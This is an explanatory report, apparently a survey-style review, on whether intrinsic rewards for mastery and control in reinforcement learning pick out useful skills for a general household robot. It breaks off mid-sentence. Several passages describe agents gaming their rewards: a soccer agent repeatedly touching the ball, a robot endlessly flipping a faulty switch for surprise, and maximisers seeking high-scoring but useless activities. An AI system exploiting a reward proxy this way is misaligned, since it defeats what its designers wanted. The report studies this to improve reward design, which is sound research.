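# Can rewards for mastery and control pick out useful skills for a general agent?

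## Background: agents that practise before they have a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Designers usually tie it to one task, such as giving 1 for winning a game of backgammon and 0 for losing. An intrinsic reward is instead based on quantities the agent can compute about itself, such as how fast its predictions are improving or how strongly its actions affect what it observes next. Researchers use intrinsic rewards to make agents explore and, more ambitiously, to have them build up a range of skills before they have a task.

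The idea comes from psychology. Harlow and colleagues introduced the term "intrinsic motivation" in 1950 to explain why rhesus monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles for long periods without any reward (Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues, *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots*, 2014). The dominant theory of the time, that animals act to correct bodily imbalances such as hunger, did not explain this behaviour. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned a version of the idea into an algorithm that rewarded a program for actions that improved its ability to predict their effects.

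### Learning from a reward

The *state* of a robot in a kitchen is its current situation, such as where its arm is, whether the kettle is full and whether the light is on. An *action* is one thing the robot can do next, such as closing its gripper. After each action, the robot enters a new state and receives a *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and it learns by changing that rule.

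The robot should not simply grab the largest immediate reward, since filling the kettle pays nothing and tea is impossible without it. It aims for the largest *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. This gives the agent a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. The discount factor also sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks. With ten decisions a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to about two seconds, which is too short for a task like boiling water.

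Many algorithms keep an estimate $V(s)$ of the return to expect from each state $s$, and correct it after every step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The next state is $s'$, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for pouring a cup of tea. The first success raises the estimate for the state just before pouring. On a later attempt, that higher estimate raises the estimate for holding a full kettle, which then raises the estimate for standing at the tap. As value spreads back to earlier states, the policy shifts towards actions that lead to states with higher estimates.

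### When the reward hardly ever comes

If only tea is rewarded and every estimate starts at zero, an agent using this formula learns nothing until it makes its first cup. Until then, $r$, $V(s')$ and $V(s)$ are all zero, so the bracket is zero and the estimates don't change, even after a thousand failed attempts.

The first success therefore has to come by luck. Suppose the robot chooses among 10 actions and making tea takes one particular sequence of 14. Choosing at random would then produce that sequence once in $10^{14}$ tries on average. In a real kitchen, many sequences make tea, but they are far longer than 14 motor commands. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes the standard example of such *sparse* rewards, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross rooms and pick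 up keys and torches, and scores only on finding an object or reaching an exit. Agents usually explore by taking a random action every so often. This works badly here because successive random actions don't move the agent in any consistent direction, so it stays near its starting point.

An obvious fix is to reward the robot for intermediate steps, which researchers call reward shaping, but this can backfire. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Similarly, a robot with a bonus for touching the kettle could tap it all day. A bonus of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is a score that the designer assigns to each state, is safe. The robot loses whatever it gained by touching the kettle when it lets go, so over a whole run the bonuses add only a constant and don't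 change which policy is best.

But someone still has to write $\Phi$, and they can't do that before they know the task. Even a known task can be a problem. In navigation, as Aubret and colleagues point out, a good step-by-step reward requires the shortest path to the goal, which is what the agent was supposed to find.

### Practising for tasks nobody has set

A general household robot is in that position. Its owner may ask for tea tomorrow, a clean oven the day after, and next month something that no engineer thought of. A *task reward* is a reward for success at a task that somebody has assigned. A *later task* (usually called a "downstream task" in papers) is one that someone sets only after a period of practice and that the agent does not know about while it practises.

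If the robot waits for each task to arrive and learns it from scratch, it faces the sparse-reward problem every time. But if practice has already given it ten abilities, such as opening a cupboard, filling a vessel and working a switch, and making tea takes five of them in the right order, it has $10^5$ sequences to search instead of $10^{14}$.

Abilities of this sort are *skills*, which are policies, or ways of acting, that the agent can reuse to bring about a certain kind of outcome. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, model a skill as a policy with a set of states in which it can start and a condition for stopping. The policy responds to the state as it runs, so a grasp adjusts if the cup has moved. A fixed recording of motor commands would therefore not count as a skill.

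They tested this in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey makes frightened sounds only if the room is dark, the music is playing and the bell rings. Making this happen takes 14 actions. The agent has to turn the light on to see the colours of the blocks, press the blue block to start the music, go back and turn the light off, and then kick the ball into the bell. An agent that can already work the light, the music and the bell needs to make only a few choices.

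No one gave the agent that goal. It received an intrinsic reward whenever a change in light or sound occurred, and the reward was larger when it had predicted the change poorly. So it went back to whatever had just surprised it and got better at causing and predicting that event. As its predictions improved, the reward shrank and it moved on. It brought about the simple effects earlier than the harder ones that build on them. This is decent evidence that skills from undirected practice can build on one another. It is much weaker evidence that the reward can determine what to practise, because the designers had already done most of the selecting when they decided that changes in light and sound, which include the monkey's cry, were the events worth noticing.

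A badly chosen set of skills can be worse than none. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) notes that skills which fit a task poorly can slow learning or lead to an inferior policy. For example, a robot with a rigid door-opening skill may fail at a jammed door that needs a push and a jiggle, while a robot choosing its movements one at a time could work this out. Discovering skills also takes computation and experience, which is worthwhile only if enough later tasks use them.

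*Transfer* is the gain on later tasks that comes from earlier practice, measured against an agent without that practice. Suppose a practised robot learns to make tea in 200 attempts and an unpractised one needs 1,000. Practice then saved 800 attempts. If the practised robot needed 1,200, transfer would be negative. Transfer doesn't count the attempts spent on practice itself. If practice took 10,000 attempts and saved 800 per task, the robot would make up for them only by the thirteenth task, which is fine if it will be used for years but not if it will do only three jobs.

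### What makes a reward intrinsic

An agent can practise without a task reward by learning from an *intrinsic reward*, which is computed from its own learning, predictions or influence. A common design adds the two rewards, $r = \alpha\, r_{\text{intrinsic}} + \beta\, r_{\text{task}}$, with weights that the designer picks. In pure practice $\beta$ is zero, so the agent learns from intrinsic reward alone.

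An agent is intrinsically motivated when it does something for its own sake, which is different from having a motive that comes from inside the agent. *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, by Oudeyer and Kaplan, illustrates the difference with a child's homework. A child who works hard because it will lead to a dream job has an internal motive, since nobody is standing over her, but it is still extrinsic, since she works for the sake of something else. Her motive would be intrinsic if she worked because she enjoyed the problems. For machines, the paper proposes a stricter test, under which the measure must not depend on what the incoming signals mean. A reward for a full battery fails this test, even though the kitchen robot's battery gauge is inside its body, because the reward presupposes that this particular signal stands for energy. A reward for surprising readings passes because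 it can apply to any gauge.

Intrinsic rewards are attractive because they don't depend on what objects such as kettles are for, so a designer can use the same formula in a kitchen and a garage. The worry is that, for the same reason, the formula may reward activities no one will ever need as much as it rewards useful ones.

### Bits, and two light switches

Many intrinsic rewards use measures from information theory, whose unit is the *bit*: the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity $X$ is the average information, in bits, that one gains by learning its value:

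$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A lamp that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. A lamp that is always on has an entropy of 0, and a dial with eight equally likely settings has 3 bits.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one quantity tells about another. It equals the uncertainty about $X$ minus whatever uncertainty remains, on average, once $Y$ is known:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

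The robot now has a working two-way switch and chooses up or down with equal probability. Up turns the lamp on and down turns it off. Before anyone knows the robot's choice, the lamp's state has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the choice removes all of it, so the mutual information between the choice and the lamp's state is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. With a faulty switch, the lamp is on or off with equal probability whichever way the robot flips it. The lamp's state again has 1 bit of uncertainty, but knowing the choice removes none of it, so the mutual information is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits.

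The two lamps differ only in how the robot's choice affects them. Both are on half the time and have the same entropy, so somebody watching only the lamps could not tell them apart.

A switch with crossed wires, where up always means off, still scores 1 bit because the robot's choice still determines whether the lamp is on. A switch that works only nine times in ten scores 0.53 bits, a loss of almost half the information. A working switch that the robot never touches scores 0 because the robot's choice never varies. For this reason, empowerment, the best-known reward for control, measures the most information that the agent's choices *could* carry into its future observations.

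### Novelty, mastery and control

Intrinsic rewards fall into three broad families. *Novelty and surprise* rewards are given for encountering states that the agent has seldom met or outcomes that it failed to predict. Novelty and surprise are closely related, but Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) distinguish them in *Novelty or Surprise?*. For example, an unknown fruit in the bowl is novel, while a familiar tap that runs hot when the robot expected cold is surprising. *Mastery* rewards are given for getting better at predicting or achieving something. The most common is *learning progress*, the recent change in error or success rate on an activity. *Control* rewards are given for being able to bring about different outcomes reliably by choice.

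Some papers group these rewards differently. Oudeyer and Kaplan separate rewards based on knowledge from rewards based on competence at reaching self-set goals, so progress in prediction and progress in achievement fall into different categories. Aubret and colleagues discuss progress in prediction under surprise. Grouping rewards by what the agent is rewarded for is more useful here, as the two switches show.

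*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* includes, among other rewards, a common surprise reward, $-\log p(s' \mid s, a)$, which measures how improbable the new state $s'$ is given the old state $s$ and the action $a$. Once the robot has learned how both switches behave, this reward is zero at the working switch but stays at 1 bit per flip at the faulty one. A learning-progress reward is positive at the working switch while the robot's prediction errors fall from one in two to none, and then it drops to zero. At the faulty switch the errors stay at one in two, so the learning-progress reward is zero apart from chance fluctuations. A control reward is zero at the faulty switch and positive at the working one, even long after the robot has nothing left to learn there.

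Mastery and control look like the better guides in this toy example, and the rest of this report is about these two families of reward. But a light switch is an easy case. A kitchen also has cupboard doors that the robot could learn to slam in forty distinguishable ways, and a smoke alarm whose reset button it may never find. If the robot spends its first months doing whatever makes it better at something or gives it more control over what happens, how much of what it learns will be useful when someone gives it a task, and how many of the skills it needs will it never have practised?

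## What the reward has to get right: finding useful activities and missing few

Whether the kitchen robot spends its first months well depends on what people ask of it afterwards. An activity is *useful* if practising it raises the return the agent can later reach, averaged over a distribution of later tasks. Written out, the usefulness of an activity $a$ is

$$u(a) = \mathbb{E}_{T \sim D}\,[\,J_T(\text{with } a) - J_T(\text{without } a)\,]$$

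Here $D$ is the distribution of later tasks, $T$ is a task drawn from it, and $J_T$ is the return the agent reaches on that task after a fixed amount of further learning. Suppose practice with cupboard doors raises the return by 0.5 on the 30% of tasks that need something from a cupboard, and doesn't change it on the others. The usefulness of that practice is $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. If the robot already knows many ways to slam the door, learning one more has a usefulness of about zero. Practice that leaves the robot with a habit it must later unlearn has negative usefulness.

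Usefulness is therefore the average transfer from practising one activity, and it depends on what the agent can already do and which tasks its owner wants done. Practising pouring helps little if a robot can't yet hold a jug, and not at all if its owner only wants clean floors. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that the best reward depends on which tasks the designer wants the agent to excel at, and he doubts that a single principle can explain all of intrinsic motivation.

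This is difficult for any reward that ignores the tasks. If a baker and a man who never cooks have identical kitchens and buy identical robots, an intrinsic reward gives both robots the same reasons to practise the same things before the first request. The practice can suit both owners only as far as their useful activities overlap. Barto expects a lot of overlap, following the psychologist White, who argued in 1959 that animals gain a broad competence from intrinsically motivated activity and can use it for many purposes. That seems right for gripping and carrying, but it is less obvious for kneading dough.

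### The best reward for a given learner

If usefulness depends on the tasks and on the learner, so does the quality of a reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, turned this into a definition. They separate the reward, which the agent learns from, from a *fitness* measure, which scores the agent's whole life from outside. The optimal reward is the one whose learner gets the highest average fitness:

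$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\,[\,F(h)\,]$$

To evaluate a candidate reward $r$ from the set $\mathcal{R}$, we draw an environment $E$ from the distribution $P$ and run the agent $A$ in it for one lifetime, with the agent learning from $r$ throughout. This produces a history $h$ of everything the agent observed and did, which we score with $F$. We repeat this for many environments and average the scores. The optimal reward $r^*$ is the candidate with the highest average.

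For the kitchen robot, $P$ could be a distribution over homes and their owners' requests, and $F$ the number of requests it fulfils in ten years. One candidate in $\mathcal{R}$ gives the robot 1 for each fulfilled request and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues call this the fitness-based reward. Because it is among the candidates, the optimal reward by definition does at least as well on average. The definition doesn't explain why another reward would ever do better than one based on exactly what the designer wants.

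An extra reward can help because the learner is limited. During the months of practice nobody requests anything, so the fitness-based reward stays at zero and the robot learns nothing from it. The designer doesn't want cupboards opened for its own sake, but a robot rewarded for learning to open them may fulfil more requests in the end. The robot could do without the extra reward if it had an endless life in an unchanging home and a learning method that always found the best policy. As Singh and colleagues point out, real learners run out of time first, so how efficiently they learn usually matters more than what they would eventually learn.

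In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) measured how the benefit changes with the limit. Their simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can see the worm but plans only $d$ steps ahead. If it is rewarded only for eating and the worm is more than $d$ steps away, all its options look equally good and it moves at random.

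The experimenters then added a bonus of $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The bonus is 0 for an action the bird took one step ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago, which keeps the bird moving systematically through the corridors. For each planning depth, the experimenters searched for the best weights on eating and on the bonus, and ran 200 trials of 200,000 steps. The bonus made no difference at depth 0, where the bird doesn't plan and so acts at random whatever its reward, or at depth 8 or more, where the bird could always see far enough ahead to reach the worm. At the depths in between, it helped a great deal. At some of them, the bird with the bonus did at least as well as a bird that planned two steps further and was rewarded only for eating.

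So a separate reward helps because learners are weak, and it should help less as they get better. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent would gain nothing from one. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reached a similar conclusion about human preferences. They argued that a person who fully understood the causes and statistics of the world would do best by valuing only descendants, but that it makes sense for people without that understanding to value food and sex too. A household robot is far from such understanding, if only because it can't foresee its owner's requests.

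The winning bonus in the worm experiment also resembles a novelty reward and has little to do with mastery or control. The experiment is good evidence that some intrinsic reward can beat the designer's own objective, but it doesn't show which kind of reward is best for building skills.

The safe bonuses from the previous section don't solve this problem. Singh and colleagues argue that leaving the best policy unchanged is a weakness when the learner can't reach that policy. Such a bonus is equivalent to giving the agent different starting estimates, which it eventually overwrites. The bonus's effect therefore fades, but a bird that can't see far enough needs a reason to keep exploring for its whole life.

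### Who knows what is useful?

A designer can use the formula to compare rewards only if they can compute $F$. Recent systems that search for rewards in this way all start with some tasks. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) splits its tasks into two sets. One program proposes a reward, a second program trains with it on the first set, and the proposal is judged by the results on the other set. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly picks the reward whose trained policy generalises best, as measured by a validation score. Held-back tasks are a sensible stand-in for later tasks if the two are similar.

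Mathematics offers a case closer to open-ended practice. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which an agent makes up definitions and conjectures from earlier ones and tries to prove the conjectures. Most of the vast number of possible combinations lead to trivial or dull mathematics, so the agent needs a measure of interestingness as its intrinsic reward. The researchers had a language model write candidate measures as short programs and kept those that led agents to the highest total on a separate reward, which was 1 for each concept they found from a preset list of well-known ones. In elementary number theory and finite fields, agents using the resulting measures found more of these concepts than agents using handwritten measures.

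This closely matches the optimal reward framework and has the same problem. Candidate measures are judged against a list of well-known concepts, so a measure that led the agent to a valuable concept no mathematician had thought of would get no credit for it. A designer who wants an agent for unnamed tasks has no complete list of what will be useful and has to hope that the intrinsic reward tracks usefulness without one. Researchers seldom test whether it does, even where they could. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) observes that exploring agents either define interestingness relative to themselves or borrow a language model's opinion, without comparing either with what people select.

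### Precision, recall and missing prerequisites

A reward can favour an activity that doesn't help with later tasks (a *false alarm*) or fail to favour one that would (a *miss*). False alarms lower *precision*, the share of favoured activities that are useful, and misses lower *recall*, the share of useful activities that the reward favours.

Suppose a kitchen offers 1,000 activities and 50 of them are useful. Reward A favours 200 activities, including 45 of the useful ones. Reward B favours 40, including 30 of the useful ones.

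| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Activities favoured | 200 | 40 |
| Useful activities among them | 45 | 30 |
| False alarms | 155 | 10 |
| Misses | 5 | 20 |
| Precision | 22.5% | 75% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of having all 3 skills a task needs | 73% | 22% |
| Chance of having all 5 skills a task needs | 59% | 8% |

Both rewards are much better than chance, since only 5% of activities picked at random would be useful. Someone watching the robots practise would probably prefer B, because three-quarters of what its robot does is useful, while A's robot spends most of its time on things like slamming doors.

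The last two rows, however, show the chance that the robot has every skill a task needs. If a task needs three prerequisite skills and the reward finds each one independently, this chance is the recall cubed, which is $0.9^3 = 0.73$ for A and $0.6^3 = 0.22$ for B. For a task with five prerequisites, like the tea in the previous section, it is 59% for A and 8% for B. A moderate difference in recall becomes a large difference in the tasks the robot is ready for, because missing one skill can block everything that depends on it.

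A reward that misses one useful activity can also keep the agent from practising others. In the simulated playroom from the previous section, the agent has to turn on the light before it can see the colours of the blocks. If the reward had left out the light, the agent would have had much more trouble finding the music and the monkey's cry, even though the reward favoured both.

A miss doesn't always make a task impossible, since the robot can try to learn the missing skill once it gets the task. With all its skills, the robot had $10^5$ sequences to search in the tea task. Suppose it lacks one skill it needs, which takes three basic actions. It then has to make seven choices instead of five, each from nine skills and ten basic actions, which gives $19^7$, or about 900 million, sequences. That is about 9,000 times as many as before, but still far fewer than the $10^{14}$ with no skills.

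The table's figures also depend on the assumption that misses are independent. If all of B's misses involve hot water, its robot may be able to handle most requests but fail at tea, soup and washing up. The average number of tasks it can do would then be higher than the table suggests, but some owners would find it useless. Recall also counts all useful activities equally, even though missing the skill of gripping a handle would be much worse than missing the skill of folding a napkin.

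The table leaves out the time spent practising false alarms. If each activity takes 10 hours to practise, A's robot needs 2,000 hours to practise all 200 activities its reward favours, including 1,550 hours on false alarms. B's robot needs 400 hours. If both robots get only 400 hours, A's robot can practise 40 of its activities. If it takes them in random order, it will learn about 9 useful skills against B's 30, so B is clearly the better reward. A's robot reaches 30 useful skills only after about 1,330 hours. High recall is therefore more useful in simulation, where a robot can practise for a long time at little expense, than on a physical robot that wears out its gripper.

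All of this assumes that the robot moves on after a false alarm, but it may not. The surprise reward from the previous section gives 1 bit for every flip of the faulty switch, however often the robot has flipped it before. A robot that finds this switch early and has no better source of reward could keep flipping it forever, and the other 999 activities would make no difference. A designer could limit the time spent on any one activity, but that only works if the program can tell when two activities are the same. Otherwise the robot could spend the full time limit on each of forty ways to slam a door.

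### When the agent searches for the highest score

Precision and recall describe how well a reward sorts a fixed list of activities. An agent that maximises its reward tests it more harshly, because the agent searches for whatever scores highest. Even a reward that matches usefulness well over ordinary activities can give its highest scores to activities that aren't useful.

Suppose a reward ranks 990 of 1,000 activities in the right order but gives its ten highest scores to useless ones, such as watching a flickering screen. A designer who checks 50 activities at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten and concluding that the reward is perfect. An agent that searches well will end up doing one of those ten. Better learning makes this problem worse, because an agent that learns less well might never find them.

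A reward that only roughly matches usefulness doesn't always fail like this. If each score were the true usefulness plus a random error, with both following bell curves of the same width, the highest-scoring activity would still be a good one, though its usefulness would average half its score. The reward fails when a few errors are much larger than any real difference in usefulness. An agent also puts together new behaviours that nobody has checked, and searching for high scores leads it to the ones whose scores most exceed their usefulness.

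The same problem arises with task rewards. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes rewards that work in the training situations their designers had in mind, but lead to unwanted behaviour when the agent maximises them somewhere new, such as on an unfamiliar type of terrain. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that what a designer wants is too complex to write down exactly, so in practice the agent always optimises an approximation. Intrinsic rewards are even rougher approximations, since nobody has tried to include the later tasks in them. Putting too much weight on a useful activity can be enough to cause harm. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, the rewards that made an agent open food boxes most often left it too little time to eat.

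Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, worked out exactly which behaviour maximises each of several intrinsic rewards. In their invented world, a machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice to inspect the machine or play with it. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display stays off. If it plays, the display stays on, and the agent's buttons set the digit shown while a coin flip sets the colour. The agent knows these rules from the beginning, so it has nothing to learn from the display.

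Inspection is the better way to gather evidence. The inspecting agent hears the same alarm as the playing agent and could generate a realistic stream of digits and colours itself, but the playing agent can't tell a late alarm from one that will never ring. Yet every policy that maximises long-run average empowerment plays, because the live display gives the agent 1 bit of control at every other step and a dark display gives it none. Policies that maximise a common surprise reward also play, as do those that maximise a reward for rarely seen observations over any period of at least 64 steps.

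This world was designed to produce the failure, so it can't be used to estimate how often the failure happens. The result is also about perfect maximisers, and a real agent might gather plenty of evidence while it was still learning. More importantly, the agent with more evidence isn't always better prepared for a later task. The inspecting agent would be better prepared to predict the alarm, but the playing agent would be better prepared to show a particular digit on the display, because the inspecting agent has permanently switched its own display off.

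Some rewards still favour better exploration when maximised, at least if exploration is judged by the evidence the agent gathers. Viteri and colleagues prove that a strictly better explorer always gains more total undiscounted information about which world it is in. The proof assumes a finite number of possible worlds, each of which the agent considers possible from the start, and a real kitchen is unlikely to meet those conditions.

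### What the agent can compute for itself

A reward could have excellent recall and still be unusable if the robot can't compute it after every action. The fitness measure $F$, for example, can only be computed by somebody who has seen the robot's whole life. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) lists the properties an intrinsic reward should ideally have. It should not depend on a task. The agent should be able to compute it from its own sensor readings and its model of the world, without outside feedback on how well it is doing. The reward should also work with many different combinations of sensors and limbs without retuning, and it should reflect the body the agent actually has.

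The demands about the body rule out more rewards than they might seem to, including a bonus for each new object that the robot's camera recognises in its gripper. The robot can compute this bonus without help, and the bonus doesn't depend on any task. But if the camera fails, the bonus stops, and the robot is no longer rewarded for practising just when it needs to learn to work by touch. Salge and colleagues argue that if an animal lost a leg or went blind, its motivations should carry over and adapt to the new situation. A robot rewarded for improving its predictions could still earn that reward by predicting the readings from its fingertips.

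A reward that carries over to a new situation must also be able to favor different activities there. A robot that has lost one of its two arms should give up on opening jars and find out what it can do with one hand. Under a control reward, the robot would stop getting reward for trying to open jars once it could no longer affect the lid, and it might start getting reward for bracing things against the worktop, without a designer having to foresee the accident.

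These demands conflict with the optimal reward framework, which favours rewards that fit one learner and one distribution of tasks as closely as possible. Salge and colleagues want a single measure that works in essentially the same way for any body in any situation, and they accept that a drive that is beneficial overall may reliably cause harm in some circumstances. For an agent whose later tasks are unknown, a general measure of this kind may be the only real option. A reward for learning progress requires only that the agent have a record of its recent errors or successes and some way to tell activities apart.

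## Rewarding mastery: practise what you are getting better at

An agent that records its successes can use learning progress as a reward. It sorts its attempts into activities, such as pouring water and closing drawers, and notes whether each attempt succeeded. For each activity, it compares the success rate over a recent window of attempts with the rate over the window before. It then usually practises the activity that has improved most, but sometimes picks one at random so that the others still get some attempts.

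If $x_{a,k}$ is 1 when the $k$th attempt at activity $a$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the learning progress after $n$ attempts is

$$LP_a(n) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=n-w+1}^{n} x_{a,k} \;-\; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=n-2w+1}^{n-w} x_{a,k}$$

where $w$ is the number of attempts in each window. An agent that is learning to predict can use its errors instead of its successes and reverse the sign, because a falling error is an improvement.

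Suppose the kitchen robot has made 200 attempts at each of four activities, with $w = 100$. For comparison, the last column gives the reward it would earn for prediction errors if it always predicted the more likely outcome.

| Activity | Earlier success | Recent success | Reward for learning progress | Reward for prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer (already mastered) | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
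| Opening a locked cupboard (impossible) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Turning on a lamp with a faulty switch (random) | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pouring water (improving) | 40% | 60% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Only pouring earns a reward for progress. A reward for prediction errors would favour the faulty switch, and more strongly as the robot got better at pouring.

The faulty switch earns zero progress only on average. With 100 attempts per window, chance typically shifts the difference between the two success rates by about 0.07 in either direction, well below the 0.2 for pouring. With 10 attempts per window, the typical error is 0.22, so the robot can't tell luck from improvement. Longer windows reduce this error but take more practice to fill. At $w = 100$, a robot with 1,000 activities would need 200,000 attempts to measure its progress once on each.

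### From errors to improvement

Schmidhuber first rewarded a program for its prediction errors in 1990, and switched to rewarding improvement a year later. He had expected the errors to shrink as the program learned, which would reduce the reward and lead the program to move on. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) explains that this fails if part of the world is random. Schmidhuber also wanted a program that would learn easy things before hard ones, which requires some estimate of how much further practice would help.

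In the 1991 system, one network predicts what the program will observe next, and another learns how reliable those predictions are in each situation. After every step, the program updates both networks and gets a reward proportional to the change in estimated reliability. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, so the program can learn to cross a familiar area to reach a place where it still has something to learn.

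Schmidhuber tested this in a small world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others deterministic. The program's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because it concentrated on the states where its predictions could improve. Random exploration is a weak baseline, but the result shows that a program can find the learnable parts of a noisy world without a designer pointing them out.

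### Letting the robot make its own list

A program in a world of 100 states can tell whether it has been in exactly the same situation before, but a physical robot almost never gets the same sensor readings twice. It needs another way to decide which experiences belong to the same activity. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, show that if a robot compares its recent errors with its earlier ones, regardless of what it was doing at the time, it can be rewarded just for switching activities. If its predictions are wrong 80% of the time when it grips objects and 5% of the time when it looks at a wall, it gets a large reward for turning from the object to the wall, although it has learned nothing. Such switches can bring more reward than real improvement.

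Their system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, makes its own list of activities by dividing up the robot's experience. At first, a single region covers every combination of sensor readings and motor commands. Once a region holds a set number of examples, the program cuts it in two at some value of one reading or command. It chooses the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of errors, and the progress in a region is

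$$L = \bar e(\text{15 examples ago}) - \bar e(\text{now})$$

where $\bar e$ is the average squared error over about 25 examples. The robot considers a number of possible actions, finds the region each one falls in, and usually takes the action whose region has shown the most progress.

In a simulation, a two-wheeled robot could make sounds that affected a toy. One range of pitches made the toy move at random, another made it jump to the robot, and a third made it stand still. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. This was hopeless when the toy moved at random and easy when it jumped to the robot. When the toy stood still, the distance depended on how the robot set its wheels, which was harder to learn. The robot tried everything for about 250 steps, then concentrated first on making the toy jump and later on making it stand still. It rarely made the sounds that set the toy moving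 at random.

Over 100 repetitions, the curious robot finished learning the harder case about 2.6 times faster than one that acted at random, and its final predictions were slightly better. But the random robot was ahead for the first 3,000 actions, because it spent a third of its time on the harder case while the curious robot was still practising the easy one. A progress reward can therefore be worse than random practice if a task arrives early.

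Oudeyer and colleagues also put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. It could turn its head, swing a leg and crouch to bite, but it had no built-in knowledge that biting works only on something in front of its mouth. In a typical run, it first just looked around, then bit and bashed in all directions, and finally aimed its bites and bashes at the right toys. The researchers then ran 200 simulations based on data from the real robot. The robot reached a period of frequent successful biting in all of them, but a similar period for bashing in only 78%. The full sequence, from looking around to well-aimed biting and bashing, appeared in 34% of runs.

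These experiments are good evidence that a robot rewarded for progress avoids noise and moves from easier activities to harder ones. They provide little evidence about whether what it learns helps with later tasks, because the researchers didn't set any. The researchers argued that predefined tasks are a poor test of a task-independent system and tempt people to measure how well a robot learns what humans learn. That concern is fair if the aim is to model how infants develop, but an owner who wants tea from a robot has to care how well it does specific tasks.

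### Getting better at reaching goals

A robot can learn to predict exactly where the water will land each time it misses the cup and still be unable to pour. Later systems therefore reward *competence progress*, which is improvement in reaching goals. The agent sets itself a goal, such as getting the cup to a certain position, and records whether it succeeds.

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) trained a single policy in this way to pursue many goals of different kinds. The agent favours the goals with the largest *absolute* learning progress. If its success at pouring falls from 60% to 40%, ordinary progress is −0.2, which would lead it to avoid pouring, but absolute progress is 0.2, which leads it to practise pouring again. In a robotic environment, the agent worked through increasingly complex goals and returned to those it was forgetting. It also coped with distracting goals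 and with changes to its own body, which a good intrinsic reward should help an agent do.

The absolute value makes noise harder to filter out, because a run of bad luck now earns as much reward as a run of good luck. With 10 attempts per window, the faulty switch would earn about 0.18 on average and pouring would earn 0.24. With 100 attempts per window, the switch would earn 0.06 and pouring 0.2. An agent meant to notice forgetting therefore needs long windows even more than one that counts only improvement.

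Learning progress is also difficult to compute and requires an evaluation step, according to *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019). Some systems average the agent's reward over several episodes of a task and compare that average with the previous one. A system called Teacher-Student instead fits a straight line to the recent rewards on each task and uses the slope to measure progress. It also doesn't need to find activities, because it chooses from a set of predefined tasks.

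### Skills from surprise in the playroom

The simulated playroom of Chentanez and colleagues, with its light switch, music blocks and toy monkey, shows how a reward can lead to reusable skills. The first time the light or sound changes in a particular way, the agent creates a skill for causing that change and a model that predicts what the skill will do. At first, the skill can start only from the state just before the change. With experience, the agent learns to start it from states that lead to that one, then from states that lead to those, until it can turn on the light from many parts of the room. Each action can also improve several skills. If the agent moves its hand towards the switch while trying to start the music, the experience also helps it learn to work the light.

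The intrinsic reward for an event $e$ is

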